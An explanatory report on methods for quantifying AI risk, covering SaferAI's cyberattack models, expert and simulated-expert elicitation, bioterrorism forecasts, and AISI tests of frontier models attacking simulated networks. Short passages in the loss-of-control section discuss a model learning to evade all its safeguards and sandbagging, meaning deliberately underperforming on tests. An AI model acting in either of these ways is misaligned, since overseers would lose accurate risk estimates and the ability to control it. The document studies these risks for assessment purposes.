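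The trees work less well for AI than for a power grid. A grid engineer can look up how often transformers and breakers fail and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI models don't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and that a capable system may find a path to failure that nobody included in the tree. The trees are easier to apply to the people and defenses around a model than to the model itself.

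### From scenarios to a baseline

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed method for quantifying such trees. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out its six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend the method for weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

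Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. They take actors from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states, and targets from official lists of critical industries. For methods, they suggest starting from the real cases that Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind analyzed in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). These lists yield 560 combinations, too many to model, so they drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded military target. They favor scenarios in which AI could make attackers more skilled, faster or able to do something new. They concede that their selection leans toward familiar kinds of attack, which they think is reasonable for a 12-month forecast.

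They then build a model of each scenario from four quantities, which are the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of each step and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives the expected annual damage. In the invented example, 50 actors each make 4 attempts a year and each success does $5 million of damage:

50 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 million = $10 million

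Analysts must judge how finely to divide an attack. Experts find a narrow step easier to estimate, and analysts can match it to a test of a single ability. But a detailed model leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for. Murray and colleagues exclude steps that attackers could skip. The steps' probabilities are multiplied together, so including an unnecessary step with a probability of 0.5 would halve the estimated risk.

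The $10 million figure is the baseline, the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Analysts need it to calculate marginal risk. Murray and colleagues estimate baselines from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and then have a specialist review them. To test the review, they gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. For one step, they had changed 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and they had warned him that some values might be false.

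### Indicators and uplift

Nobody can observe how a new model will change attackers' success until attackers have used it, so analysts need indicators, which are measurable results that stand in for what they can't observe. Murray and colleagues mainly use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which testers score AI models. They accept that they would learn more from an uplift study or from a red-teaming exercise, in which experts try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. But those cost more and soon go out of date, whereas testers can run a benchmark cheaply on each new release.

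A useful benchmark must still be hard enough to separate the best models, and its tasks must resemble the step being assessed. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five that cover the range. For each one, they ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate how likely a given group of attackers would be to complete the step with that model's help.

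In the invented example, experts might put the chance of spreading through a network at 0.2 with a model that solves only the easiest benchmark task, 0.3 if it solves the middle task and 0.4 if it solves the hardest. These estimates form a curve linking benchmark results to probabilities. When a developer releases a new model, analysts can run the benchmark and read the probability off the curve without reconvening the experts. The difference between that probability and the baseline is the uplift. The curve rests on the experts' judgment because nobody has measured how well solving a benchmark task predicts success against a defended network.

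To save effort, Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for steps whose baseline probability is above 85%. Even if AI made such a step certain to succeed, the total risk would rise by less than 18%. For a step that now succeeds 10% of the time, AI could increase the total risk up to tenfold.

### The IDEA protocol

Specialists asked for a number as a group can give a confident answer that mostly reflects whoever spoke first. Murray and colleagues use an expert elicitation procedure called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first studies the scenario and privately makes an estimate with written reasons. The group then discusses the results, especially where members disagree. Afterward, each expert privately makes a second estimate, without having to agree with the others or change their mind. The organizers then combine the second estimates.

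For each quantity, an expert answers four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

To reduce overconfidence, the protocol has each expert give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a level of confidence in the range. The three values form a three-point estimate, which the analyst interprets using the stated confidence. If two experts both give a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for the disruption step, but one is 95% confident in it and the other only 60%, the analyst should give the less confident expert's estimate a wider spread.

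The procedure is slow because one risk model can contain dozens of quantities, each of which needs an estimate at about five levels of AI ability. According to Murray and colleagues, this can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger being assessed. For this reason, Murray and colleagues have also experimented with using language models as simulated experts.

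### What AI adds

Suppose the experts conclude that a new model would raise the chance of spreading from 0.2 to 0.4 and the chance of disruption from 0.1 to 0.3. The number of successes rises from 2 to 12 a year, and the expected damage from $10 million to $60 million. If AI also lets attackers work faster, so that each makes 8 attempts instead of 4, these figures double to 24 successes and $120 million.

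| Change from the baseline | Successes per year | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $10 million |
| Attempts double | 4 | $20 million |
| Spreading rises to 0.4 | 4 | $20 million |
| Disruption rises to 0.3 | 6 | $30 million |
| Spreading and disruption rise | 12 | $60 million |
| Attempts, spreading and disruption rise | 24 | $120 million |

Separately, the three changes would add $10 million, $10 million and $20 million, or $40 million in total. Together they add $110 million, because each multiplies the effect of the others. A developer who tested each ability separately and found each increase tolerable could therefore badly underestimate the combined risk.

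AI has its largest effect on the disruption step, tripling its probability, so a defense there would also reduce the expected damage the most. Returning the probability of disruption to 0.1 would cut the expected damage from $120 million to $40 million, while reversing either of the other two changes would cut it only to $60 million.

### Which estimate matters most

The largest effect of AI isn't necessarily the largest source of doubt. To find the latter, an analyst can vary one quantity at a time across its plausible range while holding the others at their best guesses. This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. Suppose the experts gave these ranges for the world with AI, in which the best guesses produce $120 million of damage:

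| Quantity | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Resulting annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per actor | 6 | 8 | 10 | $90 million to $150 million |
| Chance of entry | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | $96 million to $144 million |
| Chance of spreading | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $90 million to $150 million |
| Chance of disruption | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $40 million to $240 million |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million | $48 million to $480 million |

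The damage per success matters most here, even though AI doesn't change it. Further tests of the model wouldn't reduce uncertainty about the damage, so an analyst who wants a better estimate of the total should look at insurance claims or past incidents first. Murray and colleagues also expect that analysts will often need to refine quantities such as damage before probabilities, because quantities aren't capped at 1 as probabilities are.

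If an official wants to know only how many times larger AI makes the risk, the damage per success cancels out, because it appears in both the baseline and the new figure. The increase is twelvefold whether each success costs $2 million or $20 million, and the chance of disruption becomes the estimate that most needs work.

### Combining the estimates by simulation

Changing one quantity at a time doesn't show how likely the extreme results are. Several estimates could be too low at once, or their errors could offset each other. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. They turn each three-point estimate into a probability distribution, a curve that shows which values are more likely. A computer draws one value at random from each curve, multiplies the values to get an annual damage figure, and repeats the process thousands of times. The results show how often the damage passes any given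 level.

Murray and colleagues use beta distributions, a family of bell-like or lopsided curves that can stay within fixed limits. For numbers such as attempts or dollars, they use a version called PERT, whose average is the sum of the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, divided by six. The range of $2 million to $20 million for a single success, with a best guess of $5 million, therefore has an average of $7 million.

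If all the ranges in the table follow PERT curves, the simulated average is about $177 million a year, well above the $120 million that comes from multiplying the best guesses. The average is higher because the experts think damage could be far above their best guess but only a little below it. There is about a one-in-ten chance that the expected damage exceeds $300 million. An official can compare this kind of estimate with a limit on acceptable risk, if someone has set one.

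When experts disagree, averaging their estimates for each step before multiplying them can distort the result. Suppose one expert puts spreading at 0.2 and disruption at 0.1, while another puts them at 0.6 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 0.4 and 0.3, and so an expected loss of $120 million. Calculating the loss separately for each expert gives $20 million and $300 million, which average $160 million. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by taking all the values in each draw from a single expert, so their results preserve the difference between an optimist's view of the whole attack and a pessimist's.

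The simulation covers uncertainty about the average, but not how much worse a single year could be. Murray and colleagues say it therefore probably understates the total risk when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modeling such extremes separately. They also treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

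### Broad bands instead of precise numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method of estimating how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. They doubt that analysts can support precise probabilities for events without precedent, so they use broad bands. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Likelihood has nine levels, of which the highest runs from about one in ten to even odds and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

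Murray and colleagues start by choosing an attacker and a target, while Wisakanto and colleagues start by going through the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors then imagine each item at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and consider which harms become possible. They trace paths forward from the system and backward from possible harms. They consider harm from incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis, as well as harm from a model that is very good at something dangerous.

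This approach covers more ground in less detail. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues reply that such a systematic search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Broad bands also hide changes that could matter to an official. If the yearly chance of a harm rose from 12% to 48%, it would stay in the top likelihood band. Assuming a loss of $1 billion, the expected annual damage would rise from $120 million to $480 million, but the risk level would stay the same. Bands are better for deciding which dangers deserve attention first than for judging whether a new model has made a known danger worse.

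The handling of disagreement also differs. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest well-justified estimate. For each group of system features, they also report the highest risk level among the scenarios. This guards against averaging away a serious warning, but it builds caution into the numbers. An official who then applied a cautious decision rule, such as maximin over probabilities, would count caution twice.

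### Measuring costs instead of probabilities

Rodriguez and colleagues focus more on what an attack costs than on how likely it is to succeed. In their view, the main danger is that AI will make expensive stages of an attack cheap, so that people with little money or skill can attempt what once took a well-funded team. They want to track the price of a basket of typical attacks, which they compare to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

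In one assessment of cyberattack risk, researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, along with other records, and chose seven common types of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and selected tests of the abilities those stages require. The last step is to estimate from the test results how much a model reduces the resources each stage takes.

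As a check on the choice of bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage of 13 major attacks since 2010 would take a colleague of median skill without AI. On average, preparing the attack tools took about 36% of the resources and gathering information about the target took about 19%. These are estimates by employees of one company about famous, successful attacks, so the shares for ordinary crime may be quite different.

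The costs of an attack's steps add up, whereas their probabilities of success multiply, and this affects what counts as a bottleneck. If AI made preparing attack tools free, an attack would still cost 64% as much as before, and a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attempts. If gathering information also became free, the budget would pay for about 2.2 times as many. By contrast, raising just one step's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the expected damage. Because a stage can be expensive but reliable, or cheap but unlikely to work, defenders who identify bottlenecks by cost would focus on different stages from those who identify them by probability.

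Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to costs because costs combine time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one unit. They regard the methods as complementary and account for costs when they estimate how many attempts attackers make. In the worked example, a 2.2-fold fall in costs could explain why attempts double. But an official can't use the cost method alone to predict how much harm to expect, because it doesn't estimate how many people would take advantage of lower costs.

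### When there is no attacker to count

Murray and colleagues expect their method to extend to loss of control, where the actor is the model itself, because these scenarios still involve a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But several of the quantities need to change.

Analysts could count the occasions on which a model has enough access to do serious damage, such as when it runs a company's servers, and estimate how often it would take a harmful action on each one. These figures would replace the number of attackers and how often each one tries, which analysts can't use. In the later steps, the model could avoid detection and people could fail to stop it in time. Past crime rates offer little help with any of these estimates. The days of human work that Rodriguez and colleagues count also offer little help, because they don't measure how hard a step is for a model.

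Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, because without the AI system there is nothing to lose control of. All of the risk is therefore marginal risk. An analyst could still compare a model with an earlier one, or with human employees who have the same access, but would then be answering a narrower question.

Copies of one model are also less independent than human attackers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.1% chance of attempting something harmful this year. If the copies behave independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes an attempt. If training instead gave the tendency to either all of them or none, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 make an attempt, and otherwise none do. The expected number of attempts is one in both cases, so an assessment that reports only averages would not distinguish a likely small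 incident from an unlikely huge one.

Safeguards can fail together for a similar reason. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case out of 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that the model has learned to evade all three, and they otherwise fail independently, the chance that all three fail rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times higher. Analysts can represent this by adding the model's ability to evade safeguards as a shared cause of all three failures, but they then have to estimate how likely the model is to have that ability.

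Tests are an uncertain guide to a model's abilities, because the model might deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike a human attacker, a model can influence the benchmark scores that analysts use, because it produces them. Murray and colleagues warn that sandbagging, or too little effort by testers to bring out a model's abilities, would make every risk estimate based on those scores too low. They expect that if analysts included this possibility in their risk models, its probability would outweigh every other estimate.

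## How far can the risk estimates be trusted?

SaferAI's method estimates annual damage, but many of its inputs are experts' guesses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. It is the fullest application so far and gives enough detail for outsiders to see where the numbers come from.

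### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The nine scenarios range in complexity from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state's hackers stealing secrets. The rest include data theft, sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Murray and colleagues compared three levels of AI help: none, the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical model that solves every task they took from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The October 2025 models solved 55% of Cybench's 40 hacking-competition exercises and 12.5% of BountyBench's 40 tasks, which involve real software flaws.

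Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine accepted. The nine estimated only one scenario, in which ten-person criminal groups attack small companies with ransomware. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

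In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. The estimate for phishing by amateurs rose the most, partly because language models already help write convincing personal emails. AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse.

In the ransomware scenario without AI, 10 groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. In the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely number of groups rises to about 12 with the AI of late 2025 and 18 with the hypothetical model. Multiplying their most likely values for each step gives success rates of roughly 11% and 14%, respectively. But the ranges around these central values are wide. With the AI of late 2025, the 90% range for the number of groups runs from about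 4 to 58.

Estimated losses fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from how Claude changed the shape of the ranges. Many of the baseline ranges had a long tail of high values, and Claude often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. For example, replacing a range of $2–20 million with one of $4–6 million can lower the average from $7 million to $5 million, even if the best guess stays at $5 million.

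### Human and simulated experts

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both human experts and Claude estimated. Claude's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance of breaking in, were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. The experts' answers implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's did, in places more than ten times larger.

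Nobody knows whether the human experts' estimates or Claude's are closer to the truth. If the experts' are, Claude's estimates for the eight scenarios that only it assessed may be far too low. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Claude made a similar mistake, sometimes estimating less uplift from a model that could solve harder tasks, even though it had been told in the prompt that this model could also solve all the easier ones.

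The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model with different instructions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) still argues for using such panels because they are cheap, anyone can rerun them as threats change, and auditors can inspect the reasoning. These advantages matter when an assessment needs thousands of estimates, but if a panel's estimates are consistently too low, that error will affect the whole assessment.

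### Comparing the estimates with real losses

SaferAI has not yet tested its models against data on real incidents. The closest it has come is a plausibility check on the ransomware baseline. That baseline implies that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Murray and colleagues scaled this up to the roughly 3,000 people they believe carry out such attacks, and got $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the world total for 2024 at $813 million.

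The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only about a fifth of the estimated loss per attack. The rest is the cost of recovery, which Murray and colleagues took from a survey of companies. The check also covers only the scenario without AI, so it doesn't test the estimated uplift.

The ransomware estimates can be properly tested because attacks are frequent. The baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 20. If investigators could identify these groups' attacks, they could detect a doubling, but they would still have to separate the effect of AI from changes in reporting and in companies' defenses, which the models hold fixed.

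### Estimates for a deliberate epidemic

Terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen, so estimates of that risk rest on much less data. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. He defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

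He then supposes that a future AI system without safeguards passes two tests. In a controlled trial, the system enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts also judges that the attack plans it helps write are satisfactory. Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed his analysis and gave their own estimates.

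A larger study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The forecasts covered any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people and a somewhat different set of AI abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

| Source of estimate | Annual chance without the AI abilities | Annual chance with them |
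|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk*, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |

All three estimates rise by a factor of five to seven, but they aren't fully independent. The reviewers had access to Righetti's analysis, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the larger study, helped him run his survey.

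Righetti's estimate of the increase in risk depends on how many people could carry out an attack and how many of them would try. He estimates that AI raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, an elevenfold increase. The risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people come from groups he considers less likely to try. He also assumes that a released virus has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people in his central estimate. On these assumptions, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

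The estimate of the proportion who would try has the weakest support. Righetti found about two roughly comparable cases in 30 years, which suggests 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest a rate closer to 0.1. Answers in his survey ranged from 0.01 to 100. He settled on 0.03 and doubled it for the world with AI. If the true rates were ten times higher, the risk would be about ten times higher.

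Public records may also miss many attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, yet some specialists told Righetti that the true number exceeds ten a year. Police and intelligence agencies could narrow the range by analyzing plots they have kept secret. Better tests of AI models would improve estimates of who could succeed, but not of how many people try. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted said that even the chance of success is hard to measure, because laboratory work relies on skills learned by practice and biological data vary so much.

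### Scenarios nobody has imagined

An estimate covers only the attacks somebody thought to model. Murray and colleagues accept that their method can't handle an entirely new kind of attack and that nine narrow scenarios don't add up to total cyber risk.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central limitation of AI risk analysis is that analysts can't list the events that need probabilities. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage looks like and has to find out how often a drug causes it. They also describe a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. SaferAI showed this tendency when it favored attacks that have been common in the past.

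The proposed remedy resembles an exercise in terrorism insurance. American insurers must estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. In one recent scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the wind and the contaminated area, and insurers worked out the likely claims for property damage, lost business and injured workers.

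Carpenter and colleagues want teams to regularly write equally detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe. Separate underwriters would estimate the probability and the losses, so the people who invent a scenario wouldn't also decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the detail to temper excessive fear as well as complacency. A vague catastrophe can seem likely until someone has to spell out every step.

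The insurance exercise is a better precedent for estimating damage than for estimating probability, because it assumes the bomb goes off and estimates only the losses. Writing more scenarios also cannot show how many remain unimagined, but an organization can check whether each new round still turns up serious dangers. If it does, the organization's earlier totals were too low.

Some of the missing scenarios are easy to think of. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. They distinguish problems that need new science from failures to apply methods that experts already accept, and much of this gap looks like the second kind.

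### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying average probabilities can give the wrong answer when the same factor affects every step. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each works 80% of the time at the half of companies with weak defenses and 20% of the time at the half with strong defenses. On average, each step works half the time, so multiplying the averages gives a 12.5% chance of success. The true figure is 26%, because most attackers who complete the first step are inside a weakly defended company.

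Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking experts to judge how likely each step is, assuming the attackers have completed the one before. In the example, the correct answers would be 50%, 68% and 76%, which multiply to 26%. An expert who forgets the assumption and answers 50% each time makes the same error again.

The models still treat the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage as independent, which ignores how people react. An easy attack would attract more criminals, and companies would add defenses after heavy losses, but the models include neither effect. Leaving out the extra criminals makes the estimate too low, leaving out the defenses makes it too high, and nobody knows which matters more. Statistical tools can link these quantities, but experts would have to guess another number for each link. Righetti makes a simpler adjustment by assuming that people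 with more laboratory skill are also more likely to attempt an attack.

A commenter on SaferAI's post suggested asking experts directly for the total annual damage, so that they could allow for these reactions themselves. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and might each picture a different attack when asked a broad one. The commenter objected that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organizers' choice of model hides this disagreement. Asking both kinds of question would show where the answers differ. SaferAI wants to do so but has lacked the time and money.

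### Experts without a record of accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether or not an attack happened, the outcome could not have shown that they were wrong.

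Superforecasters have track records, but mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or two. Evidence that their skill extends to AI or to distant events is limited. Subject specialists usually have no track record. Murray and colleagues could check only whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, but even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the group was right.

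Organizers can build a record of experts' accuracy by adding questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many ransomware attacks companies will report next quarter, and then give more weight to the experts who do well. They can test language models the same way on thousands of questions, provided the answers weren't in the training data. Someone who predicts next quarter's ransomware attacks well may still misjudge an unprecedented epidemic, but such tests would at least identify experts who are habitually overconfident.

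### Calibration without past catastrophes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the more basic objection that probabilities of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

The objection has little force against estimates of ransomware, because analysts can count new attacks every year, but it has more force against estimates of a deliberate epidemic. If the annual chance of such an epidemic were 10%, the chance of 30 years without one would be only 4%, so a 30-year record with none is good evidence against a figure that high. But the chance of 30 years without one would be 74% if the annual risk were 1%, and 96% if it were 0.15%. Analysts therefore can't use the record to tell Righetti's two central estimates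 apart. They can still check parts of his calculation, for instance by running the laboratory trial he describes or by counting foiled plots.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for loss of control. Analysts have no past catastrophes to count and no agreed list of steps to test one at a time. They can measure how often a model breaks its instructions in an experiment, but they have no data on how often such behavior leads to disaster. SaferAI had planned to extend its numerical method to loss of control, but in the comments on its post it describes its current approach as "more qualitative in nature".

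Supporters of numerical estimates reply that explicit numbers make disagreements visible and can be proved wrong. SaferAI cites the example of nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents in 1975. Critics attacked the study, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study had traced much of the danger to seemingly minor faults that regulators had neglected, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such faults. The study was therefore useful for identifying where the danger lay, even though its probabilities were disputed.

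People can use numerical estimates to expose disagreement, even about loss of control. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 20%, they can compare their reasoning until they find the step where they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century.

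Proving a number wrong is much harder. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to cast serious doubt on an estimate of 1% a year, and a catastrophe next year wouldn't refute it either. Next year's tests could refute a smaller prediction, such as how often a model will evade monitoring. A forecaster who gives a probability for loss of control could attach such predictions. Without them, the probability is a precise statement of an opinion, though it can still determine a policy if an official uses it as the top of her range of estimates.

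## What do safety tests measure, and what have they found?

In a safety test, researchers give tasks to an AI model, or to people using one, and record what happens. The results can replace some of the guesses in a risk estimate. Five kinds of test answer different questions:

- Knowledge benchmarks: does the model know facts and methods that someone could use to do harm?
- Long practical tasks: can the model carry out a complicated job, such as breaking into a network, on its own?
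- Human uplift trials: do people who have the model succeed more often than people who don't?
- Safeguard tests: how hard is it to make the model help with something its developer wants it to refuse?
- Tests of unrequested behavior: does the model take harmful actions that nobody asked for?

A model's result on one kind of test is a poor predictor of its result on another. For example, a model could know more virology than most specialists and still be of little use to a beginner doing lab work.

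### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models before release, and some also let outsiders test them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization founded in 2023, studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers also use private testers such as the security company Irregular.

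OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both government bodies as voluntary, so access depends on the company's cooperation. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its experts found two security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, they found an attack that worked about half the time, so stopping at their first assessment would have understated the product's risk.

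Testers often work with a version of a model that the public can't use. For some of AISI's cyber tests, OpenAI turned off its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, so AISI could measure the model's underlying ability. Testing without classifiers gives a better idea of what thieves could do with a stolen model. To judge the danger from the public product, officials also need to know how well the classifiers work.

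### Knowledge benchmarks

A knowledge benchmark is similar to a written exam. By December 2025, the leading AI systems outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

If a model scores high, a lack of information is unlikely to stop someone who has it. But the score doesn't show whether a beginner would ask the right questions, recognize a wrong answer or manage the physical work. A low score is more reassuring, because a model that can't answer questions about a procedure can't reliably teach it, though it might do better with a search tool or a more skillful tester. Leading models now outscore experts, so these exams can seldom provide that reassurance and are mainly useful for showing which dangers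 need a more realistic test.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, to test whether a model can carry out a long sequence of steps. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

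Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

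Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version's results on "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that includes industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. It took over that network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

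The earlier version's failure on Cooling Tower could easily be misread as evidence that it can't attack industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about that ability. Results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker who paid for more tokens might have succeeded more often.

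A high result on these two networks also supports only a narrow conclusion, because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a skeptical argument that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 can do, because the harm also depends on the public version's safeguards and on how many criminals try to use it.

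### A harder network

By May 2026 AISI's shorter tests could barely separate the best models. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. So AISI built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

The hardest test, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try.

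| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
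| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. A few months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

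GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Many attackers could afford repeated attempts at those prices.

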